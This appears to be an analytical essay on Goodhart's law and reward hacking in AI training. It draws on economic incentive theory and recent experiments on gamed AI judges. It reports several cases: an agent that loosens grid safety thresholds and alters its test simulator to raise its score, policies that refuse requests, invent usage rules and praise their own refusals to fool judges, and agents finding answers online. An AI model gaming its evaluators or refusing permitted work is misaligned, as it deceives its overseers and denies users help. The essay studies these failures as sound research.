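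*Goodhart as epistemologist* points out that some measures remain good measures when they become targets. A thermostat controls the temperature without making it a worse measure, because it measures the temperature directly. Goodhart's own example, the money supply, had only a statistical connection to prices and economic activity. So measuring the target directly, where AI makes this possible, removes a large part of the problem. It doesn't prevent tampering with the measurement, which is one form of causal Goodhart, as when a teacher improves students' grades by altering them. A thermostat can't tamper with its sensor because it can only switch a heater on and off. A robot with the same goal could hold a match to the sensor, and a more accurate sensor wouldn't stop it.

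### Adversarial: someone else wants the score

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the story behind the term "cobra effect", which may not be true, British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The authorities had treated the source of cobras as fixed, but the reward gave people a reason to change it.

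An agent can also exploit a measure without receiving any reward from it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator's measure is its goal plus an error X. The agent finds something that serves its own goal when X is positive and works against that goal when X is negative. These effects cancel out on average, so a check made in advance may find nothing wrong. But when the regulator selects for high scores, it also selects for positive X, which benefits the agent. For example, a drug company might discover that the adviser's judge overrates answers that name a specific product. It could fill the web with articles that lead the adviser to name the company's product in just those answers, which the developers' training would then favor.

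Adversaries respond to better measurement by looking for the remaining errors, but better measurement can deter cheating even if it doesn't detect all of it. A company will rarely falsify records if doing so costs more than it gains, or more than treating people well. Independent records and unpredictable audits raise that cost, and AI could make both much more common. AI could also make convincing false records cheaper to produce, so the cost of cheating may rise or fall. A policy in training can create similar pressure without an outside adversary if it learns what its judge fails to detect.

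### Can an optimizer allow for its own errors?

If the judges' reliability is known, the optimizer can adjust scores for it instead of taking them at face value, as it has so far. Suppose answer A scores 2 from a judge whose error is as large as the variation in quality, and answer B scores 1.5 from a judge whose error is half that size. The regression formula gives A an expected quality of 1.0 and B an expected quality of 1.2, so the optimizer should choose B.

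The same reasoning helps even more with heavy-tailed errors. In the power-law example with s = 0.1, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of about 2.5, while an answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of about 0.3. True quality practically never reaches 10, so a score that high is almost certainly a mistake by the judge. An optimizer that accounted for the distribution of the errors would choose the answer that scored 3. It would lose little even in an enormous search, because it would not always pick the highest score.

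Stuart Armstrong makes a more general version of this point in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). Let U be the true goal, V the proxy and W = U − V the difference between them. An agent that knows V but is unsure about W should maximize the average of V + W. If W is as likely to be any given function as its negative, it averages to zero, and the agent maximizes V just as it would if it thought the proxy were perfect.

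But people who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe something stronger, which is that maximizing the proxy would be worse than some default behavior. In a nail factory, for example, V might count straight pieces of metal and U might count actual nails. If π₀ is the default policy and π_V the policy that maximizes V, the stronger belief is

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π_V].

Replacing U with V + W and rearranging gives

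E[W | π₀] − E[W | π_V] > E[V | π_V] − E[V | π₀] ≥ 0.

The right side can't be negative, because π_V is by definition the best policy for V. This rules out more than half of the possible differences W, so W and its negative no longer cancel. The agent should now maximize V plus an average correction, which generally leads it away from π_V. The restriction is tighter for a more powerful agent, because it can raise V further above its default level.

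Readers of the post doubted that this achieves much. One pointed out that learning that π_V is bad may reveal very little about other policies. The agent could switch to a policy that exploits V in another way, and it would have no evidence against that one. Another asked how an agent with only the proxy could estimate how the proxy differs from the true goal, since this seems to require knowledge of the goal that the proxy doesn't contain. Armstrong agreed that the trick isn't enough to find a good U and called it a first step, to which people could add whatever else they know about their goals.

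For the reply to work, the agent needs a fairly accurate idea of how large the errors can be, which kinds of answers they affect, and how errors on some answers relate to errors on others. The choice between scores of 3 and 10 was easy only because the example specified the distributions of quality and error. An agent that wrongly assumed normally distributed errors would choose the 10. Better measurement can supply some of this knowledge, especially if developers compare a judge's scores with careful expert opinions on unusual answers. But estimating the errors is another measurement problem, and it is hardest for kinds of answers that nobody has checked.

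In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes, which its designers chose before it learned about its environment. They calculate that for the result to be safe on average, the score must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designers' real preferences. D measures how far the required level of safety is above what an arbitrary goal would produce, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about whichever outcome is easiest to reach. The score needs more information when p is small because any one safe outcome is then probably out of reach, so the score has to identify many of them as fallbacks.

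The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the required value is 0.5, an arbitrary goal would produce about 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information to give about one's preferences, but not obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for a coding agent by supposing that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, although people constantly generalize about what they want. They extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that grouping wouldn't help much. They leave open whether an agent could avoid catastrophe by continuing to ask what people want as it learns, which is presumably what a sensible version of Armstrong's agent would do.

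A simpler precaution is to stop optimizing when true value starts to fall. Neth considers this plausible in the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, since it requires knowing only the direction of change and not the level. But even the direction can be hard to know if the effects take years or something else is changing at the same time. In the check-up example, survival would stay flat for ten years whether or not the developers had made a mistake.

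### Worley and Shah

G Gordon Worley argues in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* that most proposals for aligning AI will fail if optimization is strong enough. One reader replied that designers can reduce the optimization pressure by using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of ordinary actions instead of always choosing the best one. If it picks from the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it ordinarily is, which limits how often the system can make a rare, disastrous error.

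In a separate discussion, Worley said that anyone who judges an AI system's alignment from its behavior should expect a large gap between the measure and the target. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that people can use much more than behavior, including knowledge of what training rewarded and tests run while the system was still easy to understand. Worley said the gap would be large even then. Shah replied that Worley was asserting that Goodhart problems are robust without arguing for it, and that restating the claim was unlikely to change anyone's mind.

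Shah also asked whether it would be good for the world if a friend became ten times more intelligent. Worley expected this to do more harm than good, because people's limited ability to reach their goals also limits the damage from their mistakes. Shah asked whether making friends less intelligent would then be an improvement, and said it would be shocking if people already happened to be at the ideal level of intelligence. Worley accepted that humanity would probably be safer from itself if it were less intelligent.

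Shah's complaint seems fair. The existence of an error doesn't show that optimization will do harm, and when errors are independent and normally distributed, more optimization keeps helping. Worley's conclusion requires a further assumption, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors concentrated on the worst outcomes. Both are possible, and the results on heavy tails show that heavy-tailed errors can make even an excellent proxy a bad target. But whether either assumption holds depends on the particular judge, and the few measurements so far support Shah's view.

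| Kind of Goodhart's law | What shrinks it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional: selection favors overrated answers | More accurate judges, or several judges with independent errors | A modest loss if errors have thin tails; if they have heavy tails, a wide enough search still finds a huge error |
| Extremal: optimization leaves the range where the proxy works | Expert checks on the unusual answers that optimization produces, followed by corrections to the judge | Failures in places that no search has reached yet |
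| Causal: changing the proxy doesn't change the target | Randomized experiments, direct measurement of the target, and sensors that the optimizer can't touch | Effects that appear only at full scale or after many years |
| Adversarial: another agent exploits the measure | Independent records and unpredictable audits that make cheating cost more than it gains | New or cheaper ways to cheat, including ones that AI provides |

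## What happens to the qualities a measure leaves out?

So far the health adviser's judge has mostly scored the right quality with some error. A judge can also score one quality perfectly and leave out another. Suppose the adviser's answers should be both accurate and clear, but the developers can score only accuracy. How much they lose by leaving out clarity depends largely on whether work on accuracy also makes the answers clearer or takes the place of work on clarity. Economists developed most of the theory of this problem decades ago, to help employers decide what to pay people for.

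### A perfect measure of half the job

In a model associated with the economist George Baker, a worker puts effort e₁ into one task and e₂ into another. The employer gains f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ but can't base pay on that gain. Pay depends on a measure g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂, whose weights may differ from those in f. Effort costs the worker ½(e₁² + e₂²), so each further unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. For the adviser, e₁ and e₂ can stand for how much training improves the accuracy and clarity of its answers, and the effort cost for whatever discourages large changes, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

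If the employer pays b for each unit of the measure, the worker does best by choosing e = bg. The surplus, which is the employer's gain minus the cost of the effort, is then

b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².

This is largest when b = f·g / |g|², where it equals (f·g)² / (2|g|²). An employer who could pay for the gain itself would get e = f and a surplus of ½|f|². Dividing one surplus by the other gives the largest share of the full value that the measure can achieve:

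(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this share and credits Baker with using the cosine to describe how well a measure fits its target.

Even a crude measure of a neglected quality can add a lot of value. Suppose accuracy and clarity are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1). A judge that scores only accuracy has g = (1, 0) and can achieve 50% of the full value. A judge that also gives clarity half the weight it deserves has g = (1, 0.5) and can achieve 90%.

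Noise in the measure reduces the share further. If the random error has variance σ² and the worker's dislike of risk is r, noise multiplies the share by |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²). If rσ² = 1, the accuracy-only judge achieves 25%. Removing all the noise raises this to 50%, which is the most that precision alone can achieve. Adding the half-weight on clarity without reducing the noise also raises it to 50%, and then removing the noise raises it to 90%. An AI system in training doesn't dislike risk as a worker does, and random errors largely average out over many answers, so the missing quality is probably a more serious fault than noise in AI training.

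A measure can even correlate closely with the target and still be a poor thing to reward. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the example of a company's earnings and its share price. Both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, but the share price also reflects long-term decisions, which a manager paid on earnings has reason to neglect. Similarly, an adviser's scores and its users' health might both look better in a year when most users have mild illnesses. Wei's rule of thumb requires a check that correlates tightly with quality, but for training, the changes that raise the score must also raise the quality.

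The same formula applies to measures that reward something useless. If only accuracy matters but the judge weighs accuracy and harmless padding equally, the best share is again 50%.

All these shares assume that the employer chooses the best b, which is b = 1 with the accuracy-only judge. At b = 2 the cost of the extra effort cancels the gain, and above that the employer would do better to offer no reward. A developer who knows that a score is incomplete therefore has a reason to train less hard on it.

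### When qualities compete for attention

Gibbons notes that Baker's simple cost function rules out a potentially important case, in which more work on one task makes work on the other harder. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) focuses on this case. It begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to teach the basic skills on the tests. On this view, a fixed salary could be better than a reward for the part of teaching that schools can measure.

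Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that rewarding a measured quality can make people neglect the others. In one of their examples, a homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time, be courteous and pay attention to detail, but can measure only punctuality. Suppose the contractor will willingly work 10 hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The value of the job is √(t₁t₂), where t₁ is the time spent on careful work and t₂ the time spent on finishing promptly. The homeowner can ask for 5 hours of each and get a value of 5. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor earns more by spending all 10 hours on finishing promptly, and the value falls to zero. The fixed fee is therefore better even if the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why home renovation contracts rarely include incentives to finish on time,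 while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers are better able to specify and check the quality of the work.

The argument applies only if the contractor does some careful work without extra pay. Language models roughly meet this condition, because they can already write fairly clear answers before reinforcement learning begins. For example, the medical model that learned to collect rubric points would have been better, by the physicians' criteria, without any training on that reward.

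Adding a term c·e₁e₂ to the cost connects this case to Baker's. If c is positive, the two qualities compete, and if it is negative, work on one makes the other easier. With only accuracy in the score, Budde's more general formula gives a best share of (1 − c)/2, which is 50% when c = 0, as before, 75% when c = −0.5 and 25% when c = 0.5. When c = 0.5, training at the best strength raises accuracy by 0.67 and lowers clarity, which the score leaves out, by 0.33 from its starting level.

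Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes

b = (1 − c) / (1 + rσ²(1 − c²)).

Noise appears only in the denominator, which is 1 when the measure is perfect. Even then, if c = 0.5, the developers should reward accuracy only half as strongly as they would if it didn't compete with clarity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete proxy without limit makes the overall result arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose a measured quality receives s₁ units of a resource, an unmeasured quality receives the remaining s₂ of 10 units, and their combined value is ln s₁ + ln s₂. An even split is worth 3.2 and a split of 9 to 1 is worth 2.2. As s₁ rises from 9 towards 10, s₂ approaches zero and the combined value falls without limit. They also find that people can do better if they can update the proxy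 as optimization proceeds.

Dividing the work can help too. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and offer strong rewards only for the first. The adviser's developers could train one system hard on calculating doses and use another, not trained on that score, to explain the results to patients. This wouldn't work for qualities that a single answer has to combine.

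### Do tools multiply the qualities that need checking?

In these models somebody could in principle add the missing quality to the score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that developers will never catch up. Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what people want. In their model, an AI system divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities, of which the developers measure K. It treats a quality of true importance w as if its importance were

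- λr + (1 − λ)w if the score includes it with weight r, or
- (1 − λ)w if the score leaves it out.

λ is how far the score, rather than what people want, drives the system's behavior. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into the qualities the score leaves out. The proof requires K, the number of qualities the score covers, to be smaller than N, the total number. They take this as an axiom because no finite evaluation can capture every quality. The axiom is plausible for most tasks, but the result doesn't establish the size of the loss, which could be 40% or a hundredth of a percent.

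Their second result is about systems that use tools. Suppose the adviser can search medical journals, look up drugs and book appointments. Each tool adds at least one quality, such as whether the adviser uses it correctly. Pairs of tools can add more, such as whether the adviser checks the right drug after reading an article. With T tools there are at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Developers who check five qualities for each tool would cover up to 91% in the first case but only about 10% in the second. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, and that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound.

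The conclusion about severity doesn't follow, because Wang and Huang assume in their proof that the harm always rises as coverage falls. They cite their first result, but it shows only that incomplete coverage does some harm. Suppose there are 100 equally important qualities, the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, λ is 0.5, and the score gives each measured quality its true weight. The system achieves 94% of the best possible value if the score covers a third of the qualities, and 99.5% if it covers only one quality, because a single quality at its true weight draws very little effort away from the other 99. If the developers instead give that quality 100 times its true weight, the system achieves only 20%. So the harm depends on how strongly training rewards the measured qualities, as well as on how many qualities the score leaves out.

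If one judge read everything the system did and gave it an overall score, and the judge generalized well, the score could give thousands of qualities roughly the right weight without anyone listing them. Wang and Huang consider this objection and answer that a single number leaves almost all the qualities uncontrolled, because it provides only one dimension of feedback however complex the judge is. This seems to be a mistake. Baker's measure is also a single number, and it achieves 100% of the value when g points in the same direction as f. Many changes in a system's behavior will leave such a score the same, but they also leave the value the same, so nobody needs to control them.

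Generalization also weakens the argument about cost, which assumes that every quality needs its own engineering work. Lean's kernel checked the whole classification proof with one fixed set of rules, and Wang and Huang accept that formal verification can be an exception. Outside mathematics, a judge can still fail for lack of evidence. If the adviser books an appointment at the wrong clinic and the judge is given only the conversation, the judge can't detect the mistake by generalizing from other conversations. Developers who add a tool should therefore give the judge a record of what the tool did.

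Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a system gains more by making its work hard to assess than by doing it better. More capability could then make the results worse. The conjecture assumes that evaluation becomes less effective as the system becomes more capable, whereas the optimistic argument expects the evaluators to improve too. Their model also contains a solution that needs no measurement. As λ approaches zero, the system divides its effort as people want, whatever the score covers, but reducing λ means solving much of the alignment problem.

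### Describing what people want in advance

An omitted quality matters most when losing it could be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes raise its score but make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The developers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

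Their bound of D/p bits quantifies this difficulty, but it assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. The second version of the theorem sorts outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, while values in different groups remain unrelated. In this version, p is the chance that a capable agent could reach the easiest group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would not help much, because similar outcomes should be reachable in the same circumstances. If the outcomes in a group are all reachable or all unreachable, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them.

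This is doubtful for the kinds of groups people care about. "Every user with a heart attack got to a hospital in time" covers a huge number of possible histories, which differ in who fell ill, when, and what each person typed. An agent that could almost never bring about one exact history might often bring about some history in the group. If p is 0.5 instead of one in a billion, the bound in the earlier numerical example falls from 2.3 billion bits to less than 5 bits. A score with 5 bits is very unlikely to be safe, but this theorem would no longer rule it out.

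The assumption that different groups have unrelated values is also unrealistic, and neither theorem would apply to a judge that generalized from familiar situations to new ones, as people do. Such a judge might still generalize badly to the strange outcomes that a strong optimizer finds. We can't use the theorems to determine how likely that is, because they assume that no such generalization occurs.

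Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if a score can contain very little information, some score, optimized to a suitably limited degree, does better than acting with no information. This holds as long as some of the best default policies turn out better than others. The result agrees with Baker's model, in which the accuracy-only score was useful at b = 1 and harmful beyond b = 2.

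### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to look for neglected qualities, because developers can test automatically whether a program works but not so easily whether other people will be able to maintain it. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its proposed changes and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work. They roughly estimated that even the four that passed the tests would have needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs.

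| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests were much more likely to have a working main function, as one would expect, but they had other problems about as often as changes that failed. Passing changes should have had fewer of these problems if the qualities strongly supported each other, and might have had more if the qualities strongly competed. Neither pattern is visible, though four changes are too few to rule out either.

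In several runs the agent also found the human developer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs. This supports part of Wang and Huang's concern about tools, because internet access made the agent more useful but also gave it a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems with automatic tests, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so maintainers' decisions are a noisy measure of quality too.

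METR allowed for this by dividing the AI models' approval rates by 0.68. This reduced the gap between the models' scores on the automatic tests and their lower approval rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. So noise in the reviews can explain some of the gap, but most of it seems to come from qualities that the tests leave out. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't solve the original problem, so the tests didn't fully measure whether the software worked either.

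METR didn't compare models trained with and without tests, so neither comparison shows that training on tests made the other qualities worse. There is some evidence that the neglected qualities improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the approval rate hardly rose, but many changes that would have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the progress was in code quality. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than adjusted approval rates, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference isn't statistically significant among only the models that were the best available when released.

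The AI models had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults, and the newest model it tested is now more than a year old. Many of the missing qualities were easy to name. Software can check formatting, and an AI judge can look for missing documentation, so developers could add both to a score with little effort. It is harder to add a quality that reviewers notice only when a particular change lacks it, such as whether a fix will break something in a distant part of the program. To assess that, a judge would have to understand the project about as well as its maintainers do.

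## Do stronger AI judges stop the gaming of scores?

A judge that understood a software project as well as its maintainers would probably be harder to fool than one that only ran the tests. Researchers test this by training the same model against judges of different quality and comparing each judge's scores with those from a more trustworthy reference, such as an answer key or a panel of stronger judges. If the judge's scores rise and the reference scores don't, the model is gaming the judge. Better judges reduced gaming in most of these experiments but rarely ended it. Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward answers that have become worse.

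### The first measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as an AI model optimizes a judge's score. Human ratings were too expensive, so the study used ratings from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The judges were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the gold model's preferences.

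The result was the pattern that Lambert describes: the judge's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. When the policy wrote n answers and the judge picked the best, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the policy normally writes, and α and β depend on the judge. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β, and is back where it started at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at 1 when d = 2, and all the gain is gone at d = 4. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

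For reinforcement learning, the formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d). The judge's size hardly affected α, but β fell smoothly as the judge grew, so larger judges allowed more optimization before quality declined. Using a larger policy did not worsen the gaming. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same d, with almost the same gap between the judge's score and the gold score.

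Both findings support the optimistic argument, but Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating them. They attributed the decline in quality mostly to extremal Goodhart, and thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge. If later models could manipulate one, the smooth trends might not continue.

### Arithmetic that a judge accepts

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems. A judge saw each problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No".

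A 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers to new problems to accepting 91%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Wang tried 12 pairings of model and judge, and none raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any stage.

The table shows the smaller model's results with judges from three families. At the start, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions.

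| Judge (billions of parameters) | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Accuracy on new problems after 150 steps (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen, 3 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen, 7 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama, 3 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama, 8 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo, 1 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo, 7 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

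Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Size was a poor predictor across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted from 47% to 89% of wrong solutions.

The mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, and then wrote

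5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

The sum is 41, but the largest Qwen judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. Training seems to have made the model more likely to produce kinds of mistakes that the judges had missed from the start.

Wang also trained both models with the answer key as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by about five points, but the smaller model showed no clear gain. The judges therefore don't account for the smaller model's failure to improve, though they do account for the steep declines under the weakest of them. All the judges gave their verdicts without written reasoning, which may have made them unusually easy to fool.

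### A judge's skill or its lead?

A judge might resist gaming because it is good at judging, or because it is better than the policy it judges. The difference matters for the optimistic argument. Any improvement in judges helps if resistance depends on the judge's skill, but if it depends on the judge's lead over the policy, progress that improves both equally does not reduce gaming.

Wang measured a judge's skill as the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, and its lead as the log-odds of that probability minus the log-odds that the policy solves a problem. The 3-billion Qwen judge had a lead over the smaller model of

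ln(0.844/0.156) − ln(0.33/0.67) ≈ 2.4,

while the 7-billion judge had a lead over the larger model of only about 1.5. If the lead protected a judge, the 3-billion judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, training fooled it about 3.5 times sooner, and more deeply.

Across all 12 pairings, the depth of the gaming correlated at −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with its lead. This suggests that skill matters more, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Wang therefore leaves open what happens when a policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

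### Judge error and rubric omission

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment for the health adviser, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using rubric scores as the reward. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers of one version during training, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored those of another. A panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, applied the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge matched the panel on about 83% of the criteria and the strong judge on about 92%.

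At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge but stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. The lack of an upward trend with the strong judge is at least as encouraging as the lower share, because it suggests that training was not making the model steadily better at fooling that judge.

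The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of the errors, the judge gave credit for an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a drug but not its dose when the criterion asked for both. In another third, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In most of the rest, the answer made a related but different point. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters gamed the weak judge about as much as the one with 7 billion did, which again suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead over the policy.

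All of this is judge error, in which the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward the wrong thing because the rubric leaves something out. To isolate rubric omission, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare medical answers from the original model and the model trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%.

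The panel judged the answers without the rubric, on scales from 1 to 7. It rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but lower by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% required the judge to check that a statement was true or that a fault was absent. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a physician can list what an answer about chest pain should mention, but not every false or distracting thing it might say. The theory of omitted qualities predicts this sort of loss even if the judge makes no errors.

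Overall quality declined less with the stronger judge. In medicine, ratings made without the rubric fell 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell 1.65 and 0.31 points. But the panel rated the model worse after even the best of these runs than before training. Fixing the remaining decline probably requires different criteria.

The strong judge looks better on one external test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge improved until the end. However, criteria that reward answers for including things also make up about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight, so it may miss the same faults. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version only once. Their panel consists of AI models,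 though it agrees with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

### Training on an overall opinion

Without a rubric, the panel could tell that the answers had become worse. A developer might therefore drop the rubric and reward answers based on a capable judge's overall opinion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to imitate its ratings. Some judges gave a rating immediately, while others reasoned in writing first.

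On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds of judge agreed with the large model almost equally well. But when policies were trained with the immediate judges, the large model's ratings eventually fell, as in the 2022 pattern. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high ratings from the large model too.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that reasoning had not solved the problem, although the ratings alone could have suggested it had. The policies had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage rule that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. In a creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred these answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

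The policy behind this result had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the judge it gamed. It found a weakness by trial and error, which doesn't require understanding the judge. Liu and colleagues had included instructions in the judges' prompt to guard against such answers. So an overall opinion can detect faults that a rubric omits and still be unsafe to optimize.

The result also weakens other evidence that relies on AI reference scores. If the judge and the reference share a blind spot, the reference will understate the gaming. Shared blind spots are especially likely when the judge learned from the reference, as it did here and in the 2022 experiments. Using a panel of models from three companies reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Checking against an answer key avoids the risk, but a developer who has an answer key can use it in place of the judge.

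The experiments are also limited by their small models. Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and Mahmoud's at most 32 billion. The leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable, both as policies and as judges, so a figure such as 15–21% is unlikely to apply to them. The finding that better judges allow less gaming is more trustworthy, because it has held for judges from a few million parameters to more than 100 billion. None of the experiments shows whether it would hold for a policy that deliberately tried to deceive its judge.

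### Can developers pick a good judge in advance?

If better judges help, developers need a way to recognize them before training starts. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are alike except for a deliberate fault in one, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. Eight models picked the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, scored 79.9%, behind a model with 3 billion and another with 8 billion. Every model was weak on at least one category of fault, and one picked the sound answer only 21% of the time when the other answer had appropriate hedges removed.

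The same paper describes a repair that takes little compute. It estimates which direction in a reward model's internal representation is associated with being fooled, and removes that direction from the final scoring step. This raised the models' results on the targeted categories by about 21 points. But nobody trained a policy against the repaired models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would find other weaknesses.

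Fixed tests seem to only partly predict how well a judge will resist gaming during training. Wang's measure of skill before training predicted how deeply training would fool a judge. But in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the more capable of four large judges stayed more accurate during training, and less gaming remained, although all four had performed similarly on a fixed test. Fixed tests contain mostly familiar mistakes, so they can miss the unfamiliar ones that training finds.

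A more informative test compares judges during training, on tasks where a program can check the results. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. With the SeekJudge judge, the judged success rate rose by 13.7 points, of which rule-based checks confirmed 9.5. With another judge, CUAJudge, it rose by 30.1 points, but the checks confirmed only 5.1, so a developer who saw only the judges' scores would have picked the worse judge.

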